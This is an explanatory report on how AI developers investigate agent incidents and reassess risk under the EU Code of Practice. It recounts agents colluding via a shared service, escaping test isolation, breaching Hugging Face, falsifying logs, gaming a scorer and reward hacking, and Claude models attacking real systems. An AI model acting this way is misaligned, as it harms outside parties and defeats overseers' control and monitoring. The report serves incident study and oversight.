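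Each layer needs a different repair. Blocking the agent's network access does not change its tendency to use other people's passwords, and retraining the model does not help if staff dismiss the next alert.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are choices made in development, such as training data, learning methods and the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the specific task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, interprets, decides or acts, and they usually result from system or contextual factors. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions and an agent obeys them by sending private data to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor, the lack of a filter for such instructions is a system factor, and treating the page's text as a command is a cognitive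 error.

To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have three kinds of evidence:

- activity logs, including the user's requests, the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before acting
- documentation of the system, and access to the system itself
- information about the tools the agent used, including their permissions, errors and security weaknesses

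The approach borrows from aviation, where the standard classification of accident causes also covers supervision and organisational practices. But its own three groups have no separate place for monitoring or management decisions, so an investigator has to add both.

### Why the evidence can mislead

A model can respond differently each time it gets the same input, so the developer learns almost nothing from rerunning the logistics task once without seeing the behaviour again. If the behaviour occurs in one run out of 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

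Problems introduced in training are difficult to trace to a cause even when the developer knows exactly what it changed. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although no line of code was faulty. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI suspected a combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

Logs can be incomplete, and an agent may also falsify them. In the Hugging Face breach, some agents found ways to log one command while running another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts examined. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

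A model's chain of thought may not match what drove its behaviour, even when it seems to explain it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) described how Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic treated the events as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. In September, the company withdrew that interpretation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written.

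The model's chain of thought can also make automated monitoring less effective. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the most serious of these transcripts, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the chain of thought included and about 50% with it removed.

Finally, the records of an incident may be split between companies, especially when a start-up has built its product on another company's model. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they were investigating the same attack only when they compared their findings. OpenAI had found Hugging Face passwords among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server.

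### Replaying the incident

A developer can get beyond the model's own account by replaying the incident. It restores the situation just before the harmful step, runs the model many times, then changes one condition and repeats the runs. Suppose the developer of the coding agent does this in a closed copy of the logistics company's network, with 100 runs per condition:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent tries a found password | Runs in which it gets in |
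|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 42 | 42 |
| Previous version of the model | 39 | 39 |
| Instructions name the systems it may use | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguard repaired | 41 | 0 |

In these invented figures, the safeguard now stops every break-in, but the agent tries about as often as before. Its disposition is therefore unchanged, and it could get through the next weak safeguard. Clearer instructions have a large effect on how often it tries. The difference between 42 and 39 is well within chance for 100 runs, so the developer has no good reason to blame the latest update.

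Changing one condition at a time can miss causes that work only together. A long time limit might be harmless on a solvable task but dangerous on an impossible one, so the developer should also test likely combinations. If the replay begins after the agent has already misbehaved, the model may simply continue the pattern. A replay also cannot restore a live company's network exactly, so the model may recognise the copy.

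### What happened before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's technical report on the breach covers all five layers, though not equally well. The company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a program through a specified weakness. To measure the models' full ability, it ran the test without some of the safeguards used in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they shared an internal service for installing software and used it to get out of the test environment.

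The trouble had started months earlier:

- **May:** During training, agents that could not reach the files they needed began leaving notes for one another on the shared service. By 26 May, some had used it to get online. An internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
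- **5 to 7 July:** After the agents' traffic had crashed the service, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, closed the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests.
- **8 July:** Agents were online again, within about a day of the restart.
- **11 to 13 July:** Using leaked passwords and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, agents ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
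- **19 and 20 July:** Another alert prompted an investigation, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, a model trained to be unusually persistent, and messages from other agents. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

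The 93% figure is strong evidence that unsolved tasks mattered, but it doesn't show how. Agents stuck on an impossible task presumably work longer, so the extra time could be part of the explanation. A replay with equal time limits for solvable and unsolvable tasks would help separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of being stuck, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible by the intended route. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 22%, since nobody can properly solve an impossible task. Either the creators overestimated, or some of the answers OpenAI counted as correct came from cheating, in which case the test was rewarding the behaviour that led to the breach.

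For the training layer, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from earlier training runs. It found increasing reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing the original, broke into where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed the surrounding systems more often, and improper exchanges between agents became more serious.

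These are trends rather than proof, because OpenAI did not train a comparison model without the faulty tasks. Anthropic's later work somewhat supports them. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a model it had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

OpenAI tested its product safeguards by running a model with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. The model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI does not name the model. It was probably not the internal research model mainly responsible for the breach, because OpenAI told METR that it had encrypted that model and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but investigators can learn little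 from a frozen copy that nobody may run, even in isolation.

OpenAI explains the organisational causes least fully. It acknowledges that early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. It does not explain why on-call staff let the June run continue, or why the internal team's observations in May did not lead to a halt. Its description of the breach as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" fits poorly with its timeline, in which agents got online in May, June and July.

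CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company that OpenAI retained to assist its outside lawyers, helped validate the key findings. OpenAI doesn't say which findings these were or what CrowdStrike concluded about each, so readers can't check the validation themselves.

### What the outside investigators could examine

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities, carried out a separate inquiry with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, and they interviewed nine researchers.

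They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had recognised in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR and OpenAI disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to steal. According to METR, they had worked out how to generate the correct answers within hours, but assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

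The remedy depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were trying to get answers, OpenAI could reduce the incentive by keeping answers off outside platforms. If they were trying to fool the scorer, that would help little, and it would make more sense to remove impossible tasks or let an agent report that a task cannot be done.

METR could establish little more about the causes. OpenAI had set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreed questions covered the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation, and whether the test itself had contributed. They excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and remedies were adequate. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its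 claims.

Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. METR caught several errors and warned that there were probably more. It noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have detected any.

Critics objected that OpenAI had dictated restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The company could redact any non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It stood by its conclusions but admitted that its judgement calls in drafting and editing were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators.

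The criticism of the investigation's scope is stronger than the criticism of its access to data. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and supplied much fuller records when they pointed out gaps. But the terms excluded the questions about training and management that are most important to answer in a root-cause analysis.

### Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents from 2026. In each, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a secret from a practice target. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the outside partner's test environment left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked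 by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth. It read the models' chains of thought, paused the transcripts to question the models, and examined their internal activity. It learned the most from replaying key moments under altered conditions.

Before the upload, signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be, from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs, so better recognition of them would not have been enough to stop it. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

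Claude Opus 4.7 failed in a different way. It recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission, because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target. Adding a record of the company's long existence barely changed how often it continued, from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. None of the original instructions had defined which systems the models could attack, so in this case the replays suggest a specific and easy corrective measure, which is to define those systems in the instructions.

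A third model, built for internal research, searched for other targets after its assigned one had shut down. When Anthropic gave it a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it used that option in every replay within four turns of detecting the shutdown.

Anthropic also traced part of the problem to one of its own decisions. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. It chose the version without them, partly because staff found it more usable, and now regards leaving them out as a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic started from a common saved version and trained a branch with more of these exercises. The branch had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. This is closer to a causal test of training than anything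 OpenAI has reported, although the sample was small and another model did the scoring.

The company found no single root cause, which is reasonable because the incidents involved different models and several layers failed. But the assessment concentrates on the models' behaviour and does not explain how the faulty connection went unnoticed from the earliest incident in January until the summer.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can dispute the company's reading of the worst case. But they cannot inspect the training data, run the internal research model, or verify that a search of 481 million transcripts found no other incident of similar severity. Caution about that search result is justified because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident.

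### The case for independent investigators

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out the access that METR considers necessary. Researchers should be able to:

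- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts and interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents
- ideally, have parts of the training data removed to see whether the behaviour changes

METR also wants investigators to judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts quickly.

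The six days at OpenAI fell well short of this. Anthropic has promised more for its four incidents, including an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the incident period, and permission for staff to share confidential information. No findings from that inquiry seem to have appeared by early December.

Even when an outside reviewer has wide access, the public may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the pace of research rather than an incident, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk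 Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that under an earlier arrangement Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, although it made no redactions in that case.

Companies have reason to limit outside investigators' access, since they have secrets to protect and transcripts of attacks can teach others to repeat them. But an investigator who depends on a company's invitation has to consider whether a harsh report will prevent future invitations. Some critics therefore want the law to require companies to admit investigators after severe incidents, as in aviation. The Code's reporting commitment does not require this.

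The companies' promises deal more with responding to an incident than with explaining it. OpenAI plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Such a rule might well have stopped the run on 27 June. The plan does not set a minimum scope for the investigation that follows or give outsiders a right to examine it. Anthropic has promised to publish regularly what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

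### Telling causes from symptoms

OpenAI's repair of early July is a good example of treating a symptom. Staff closed the weaknesses that the agents had used, but sent persistent agents back to impossible tasks beside the same shared service. The agents found another way out. Several questions can help a reader judge whether an analysis has gone deeper than that repair did:

- **Does the behaviour change when the supposed cause is removed?** Anthropic's replays with clearer instructions meet this test for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's account of impossible tasks is plausible but has not met it.
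- **Does the explanation cover earlier events?** A cause that accounts for July but not for May is probably only a trigger. Near misses are especially useful here, because they show which conditions were present each time.
- **Has the developer tested a rival explanation?** "Reward hacking" names a kind of behaviour. It becomes an explanation only when the developer shows which tasks rewarded it and considers what else could have produced the same result.
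- **Does the analysis reach decisions by people?** If it ends with a wrong setting, it should go on to ask who could have noticed the setting and why they didn't.
- **Does each cause have a remedy that could visibly fail?** "Improve alignment training" is too vague. A release test with a limit fixed in advance, like the paired-CV test for the screening tool, can visibly fail.
- **Can someone without a stake in the answer repeat the key experiment?** For the Hugging Face breach, that would require OpenAI to let an outside team run the locked research model in a secure environment.

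## Revising the risk assessment and the decision to accept the risk

Before releasing a model, a signatory of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and give the AI Office its reasons. A serious incident can undercut those reasons, so after finding out what went wrong, the signatory must also reconsider its decision. Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and mitigate the risk. Unlike Article 55, the Code also specifies when to start again after an incident.

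### How a signatory accepts a risk

Measure 1.2 of the Code divides a full assessment into four steps. The signatory identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The identified risks always include these four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

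For these four risks, Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to define tiers in its Framework. A tier is a measurable level of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. The Code allows other criteria only for risks outside the four. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, was published on 28 May 2026 and has three tiers for cyber offence. A model in the top tier can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The published framework defines no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory".

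The signatory must also include a safety margin, because tests may not reveal everything a model can do, the model may improve later and users may bypass the safeguards. In section 2.3 of its framework, OpenAI treats the result of a single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. But the final step is a "holistic judgment", so an outsider with the same test results could not predict OpenAI's decision.

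Tiers based on a model's abilities can miss tendencies that an incident reveals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed a tendency to attack outsiders when nobody had asked them to. A model in any tier can have that tendency, and discovering it may not move the model to a higher tier. Under the Code, signatories may include tendencies in their tiers but are not required to.

### How an incident reopens the assessment

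Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must consider serious incidents, along with test results and monitoring data, throughout the model's life. Depending on what it finds, it must broaden its risk assessment, deepen it or carry out a full one. Under Measure 2.1, it must also consider serious incidents and near misses when it lists the risks its model could pose. An incident can therefore add a new risk to the list, such as agents using a shared service to plan an attack together.

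The most important trigger is in Measure 7.6, which requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risk. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment under the same condition, so the signatory can't just edit the report.

The scope of this duty is open to dispute. One of the examples in Measure 7.6 is that serious incidents or near misses "involving the model or a similar model have occurred". Read literally, this example would require a full reassessment after any near miss at a company with a comparable model. A provider could argue that the examples only illustrate the rule, so an incident counts only if it weakens the justification for accepting the risk. Measure 1.3 gives the literal reading some support because it includes a qualifier that the example in Measure 7.6 lacks.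 Under Measure 1.3, incidents are a reason to review the Framework if they are "likely to indicate" an unacceptable risk. The narrower reading is more practical, but a signatory that relies on it should record why the incident did not weaken its justification.

OpenAI's framework gives a serious incident as an example of a reason to update the report, but it doesn't mention near misses or incidents with other companies' models. It is also looser than the Code on regular updates. The Code requires a new report every six months for a signatory's most capable models, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI promises only to "determine whether" to update, and sees no need if capabilities have not "materially" changed. A new tendency to attack outside systems is not a new capability, so under OpenAI's wording it would not by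 itself require the six-monthly update.

Counting incidents with similar models makes sense because competitors train their models in similar ways. Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that had waited for a report about its own model would not have learned of such break-ins.

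Measure 1.3 requires the signatory to review the Framework itself, checking whether its procedures suit the signatory's models and whether staff have followed them. If the signatory finds a risk of future lapses, it must draw up a plan to prevent them. In the case of the coding agent that broke into a logistics company, the signatory would address a fault in one model's tests in the Model Report. If every model had gone through the same inadequate tests, or staff had skipped a required test, the signatory would need to address the problem in the Framework too.

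| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Consider information about serious incidents | Continuously |
| Update the Model Report after an incident | "Within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds |
| Update it because of a deliberate change to the model | Before the changed model reaches the market |
| Regular update for the most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
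| Review the Framework | When there are reasonable grounds, and at least every 12 months |
| Update the Framework after a review | Without undue delay |
| Give the AI Office either updated document | Within five business days of its internal approval |

The five business days start only when the signatory has approved the update under its own procedures, so slow approval also delays the AI Office's copy. The signatory is under some indirect pressure, because the four-weekly incident reports continue until it has dealt with the related systemic risks.

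### Conditions written down in advance

After an incident, a company has incentives to conclude that its original decision was sound, because withdrawing a model is expensive and customers depend on it. The Code counters this by requiring the company to list beforehand, in its Model Report, the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). If one of these conditions occurs, that is a reason to update the report under Measure 7.6.

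How well this works depends on the wording. The developer of the coding agent could have written either of these versions:

| Easy to argue about | Easy to check |
|---|---|
| Significant new evidence of unsafe behaviour | One confirmed case of an agent entering a system outside its task |
| A material change in use | More than 1% of customers' runs last longer than the longest test |
| Safeguards become less effective | Monitoring misses more than 5% of planted test cases |

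An engineer can establish from the logs that a condition in the second column has occurred, while the first column allows managers to discuss for weeks whether the evidence is significant.

OpenAI says in section 2.5 of its framework that it documents such conditions, but the published text does not list them. An agent reaching the internet from a closed environment would have been an obvious condition to include. Some of OpenAI's agents had done this by 26 May, more than six weeks before others broke into Hugging Face. The framework may not have applied to those agents, however, because they were still in training and OpenAI applies it to internal models only "in some cases".

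A provider can also choose conditions that are unlikely ever to occur. The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, so it can compare the conditions with those of other companies, which the public usually can't do.

### One escape in 10,000 runs

Suppose the developer of the coding agent had accepted the risk based on 10,000 test runs. It defined an escape as a run in which the agent enters a system outside its task, and set a limit of 4 escapes in 10,000 runs. The developer recorded no escapes in the tests.

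The true rate could still be above zero even though no escapes occurred in the 10,000 tests. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no escapes is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.0 in 10,000. The developer could therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 3.0 in 10,000. The developer released the model because this was below the limit.

After the break-in, staff reread the test logs and discover that the agent had reached an outside server in one of the runs. The automatic check had missed it. The developer now has to find the rate at which the chance of *at most one* escape falls to 5%:

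(1 − *p*)^10,000 + 10,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^9,999 = 0.05

The result is about 4.7 in 10,000, which is above the limit. The model has not changed, but the developer can no longer justify accepting its risk because of one overlooked run.

The break-in happened outside the tests, so it does not belong in this count, but it may weaken the justification more than the overlooked run does. Both figures apply only to situations like those in the tests, and the test environment contained no leaked passwords like those the agent used in the break-in. In the developer's replay, the agent broke in during 42 of 100 runs. If one in 500 customer tasks puts a usable password within reach, at that rate the agent will escape in about 8.4 of every 10,000 runs, more than twice the limit.

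More tests of the old kind would never reveal this, so the developer has to change the tests. A million runs without an escape would lower the calculated upper bound on the escape rate to 3 in a million, but the rate in real use would stay the same.

OpenAI had to give up a similar assumption. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the Hugging Face breach showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A risk assessment that relied on isolation would no longer have been justified that week, however well the model had scored on tests.

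An incident can also show that the limit was wrong. If customers run the coding agent a million times a month, a limit of 4 in 10,000 permits 400 escapes a month. The developer may have accepted this because a second barrier would stop nearly all of those escapes from doing harm. If that barrier doesn't work, the developer needs a stricter limit and has to check every other model it accepted under the old limit.

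### When the risk is no longer acceptable

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or foreseeably soon won't be, it must do three things before proceeding:

- hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary
- add safety or security measures
- carry out another round of risk identification, analysis and decision

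The Code does not rank the options in the first point. The coding agent's developer might only need to cut off the agent's internet access while customers continue to use the model for other work. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can impose this restriction within minutes. A developer that has published its model's parameters for download can stop offering them, but it can't get back the copies already downloaded. It therefore has a strong reason to use a wider safety margin at the start.

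The Code is less clear about whether the model can stay in use during the reassessment. A provider could argue that its old decision stands until it makes a new one. The stricter view is that a signatory has no valid decision to rely on once its justification no longer holds. Measure 4.2 gives the stricter view some support, because it requires action as soon as an unacceptable risk is foreseeable, before the new assessment confirms it. At the least, a signatory should restrict whatever function caused the incident while it reassesses the risk.

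A repair may also have to wait for a new assessment. If a signatory is updating its Model Report because of a deliberate change to the model, it must finish the full assessment before releasing the changed version. Retraining a model to stop it from using other people's passwords could alter its behaviour enough to trigger this rule. A filter that blocks the passwords probably would not, so the signatory could install it at once and retrain later.

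Measure 4.2 has no exception that lets a company proceed with an unacceptable risk because its competitors are doing so. This matters because companies have found it hard to keep their own promises to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, arguing mainly that risk depends on what all the leading developers do, not on one company.

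That policy is voluntary. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and other legal requirements, with its own tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. So the February 2026 change did not release Anthropic from Measure 4.2. However, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and a company could try to make those criteria depend on its competitors. The AI Office told signatories in July to use such "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

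In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused two weeks of training for deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold, Axios reports. One reason was the Hugging Face breach. Another was early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it has no plans to release the model.

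### Who makes the decision

The Code does not say who in a company must accept the risk. Commitment 8 instead requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities, and Measure 8.1 presumes that a signatory has done so properly if it follows this model:

- **Oversight** lies with a board committee or another independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risk lies with executives who run the business, such as the head of research or of product. They also manage the response to serious incidents.
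- **Support and monitoring** lies with an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products.
- **Assurance** lies with someone like the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the other arrangements work.

Under this model, the executive who wanted to release the coding agent would also manage the response to the break-in. This has an advantage, because the head of product can switch off a product immediately, but that person would also lose most from a finding that the release was a mistake. The chief risk officer is supposed to counterbalance this conflict of interest, and Measure 8.2 requires the company to give that officer enough staff, money, information and computing power. The rules are simpler for small and medium-sized companies.

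The division of roles is difficult enough that the European Commission published a study of it in October 2026. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* finds that Measure 8.1 needs more clarification than the rest of Commitment 8, and offers companies a checklist.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and advises whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited exercises oversight. The Frontier Governance Framework does not require anyone new to take part when OpenAI reconsiders a decision after an incident, so the people who accepted the risk may review their own judgement.

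Who does the analysis also matters. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report was right, OpenAI disbanded the team in the same month as the breach, when it most needed people who knew the earlier assessments but had no product to defend.

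A company can reduce the problem with little effort by having someone who did not approve the first decision lead the second. The Code does not require this, but it does require the Model Report to describe how the company made its decision and whether outside evaluators contributed, so the AI Office could at least see if the same people had approved both decisions.

### How a provider can avoid reopening the question

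Most of the triggers depend on words such as "reasonable" and "materially". These words still limit what a provider can claim, since a provider with clear evidence in its logs cannot reasonably say it had no grounds. But the provider is the first to apply them, as it is with the definition of a serious incident, and if it considers the damage to its justification immaterial, it will not submit a new document.

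A provider may also present a patch as restoring the old justification. In the example, the developer could block the passwords that the agent used and then try to get back under its limit quickly by running more tests. With one escape on record, it would need only about 1,900 more runs without another escape to bring the bound down from 4.7 to 4 in 10,000. Even a model whose true escape rate was exactly at the limit would pass that test almost half the time. If the developer has changed the model, it should not count the old runs, because they describe a different version. It would then need about 7,500 runs of the new version without an escape, and these would have to include tasks with passwords within the agent's reach.

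Replaying past incidents is a better check. Before OpenAI redeployed a model that had pursued misaligned actions inside the company, it reran a small set of the earlier situations with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be low in severity. This is good evidence that the new safeguards would have helped in the known cases, but weaker evidence about future ones, because the designers of a safeguard usually know which failures it has to catch.

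The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the objection more sharply in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. He accepts gradual development if a company uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but compares patching "the marginal issue over and over" to sitting on a time bomb. A reassessment should therefore name the assumption that failed and the evidence that replaces it, not just state that the vulnerability has been fixed.

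### The case against reopening everything

A full risk assessment takes a lot of time and effort. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic assessed the risk that one model, Claude Opus 4, might sabotage its work. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents at once (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Six analyses on that scale, done one after another, would take three years, and by then the models would no longer be in use.

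Strict rules could also make companies less honest. Often only the developer knows about a near miss. If recording one automatically led to months of extra work, an engineer might log it as an ordinary bug, and the company would lose the information the rule was meant to produce.

These are good arguments against repeating the whole assessment, which the Code does not require. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory need not redo parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The coding agent's developer could keep its work on biological weapons and redo only the parts on cyberattacks and loss of control. As a first check, someone could spend an afternoon comparing the event with the reasons and conditions in the Model Report and noting any contradictions. Only a contradiction would lead to new tests. This makes even the literal reading of Measure 7.6 workable, since a "full" assessment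 after a minor near miss could consist mostly of references to the old one.

### What OpenAI has revised since the breach

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios, the company said that its new safety measures were part of a general tightening as models become more capable, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the measures include closer monitoring throughout development, which adds about 20% in computing overhead.

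In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of this kind for a leading model. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. Such a rule would suit the Hugging Face case, where the trouble began during training. In November, OpenAI said it was monitoring most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

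OpenAI's practices have changed, but as of early December it does not seem to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework, a revised Frontier Governance Framework, or a Model Report updated because of the breach. The AI Office may have received documents that the public has not, since Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. However, OpenAI has promised to publish changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, and its reasons for them, within 30 days of any material update. Unless it missed that deadline, it made no such update between the July breach and the beginning of November.

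## How the AI Office checks and enforces corrective measures

When a provider of a general-purpose AI model tells the AI Office that it has repaired the model or its safeguards, the AI Office can ask for proof. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has also been able to fine providers that refuse or give misleading answers. National authorities have separate powers over most high-risk systems.

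According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office normally starts with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers only when these are not sufficient. The dialogues can get a safeguard repaired quickly, but outsiders rarely learn what the AI Office asked for or accepted.

### From a question to a fine

| Power | When the Commission can use it | The provider's protection |
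|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level | Stated reasons; a chance to object to outside experts |
| Request measures (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; mitigation also requires an evaluation that raised serious concern | A right to respond; the option of offering commitments |
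| Impose a fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days to reply, court review |

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can demand the documents that Article 55 requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For the coding agent that broke into a logistics company, this could include logs of test runs from before and after the repair. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete. Articles 91 and 92 do not mention interviews or visits to a company's offices, although JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) lists questioning staff among the officials' powers.

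Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can conduct an evaluation on two grounds, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the Member States. It can check compliance if the developer's information was insufficient, or investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The second ground does not require a failed information request.

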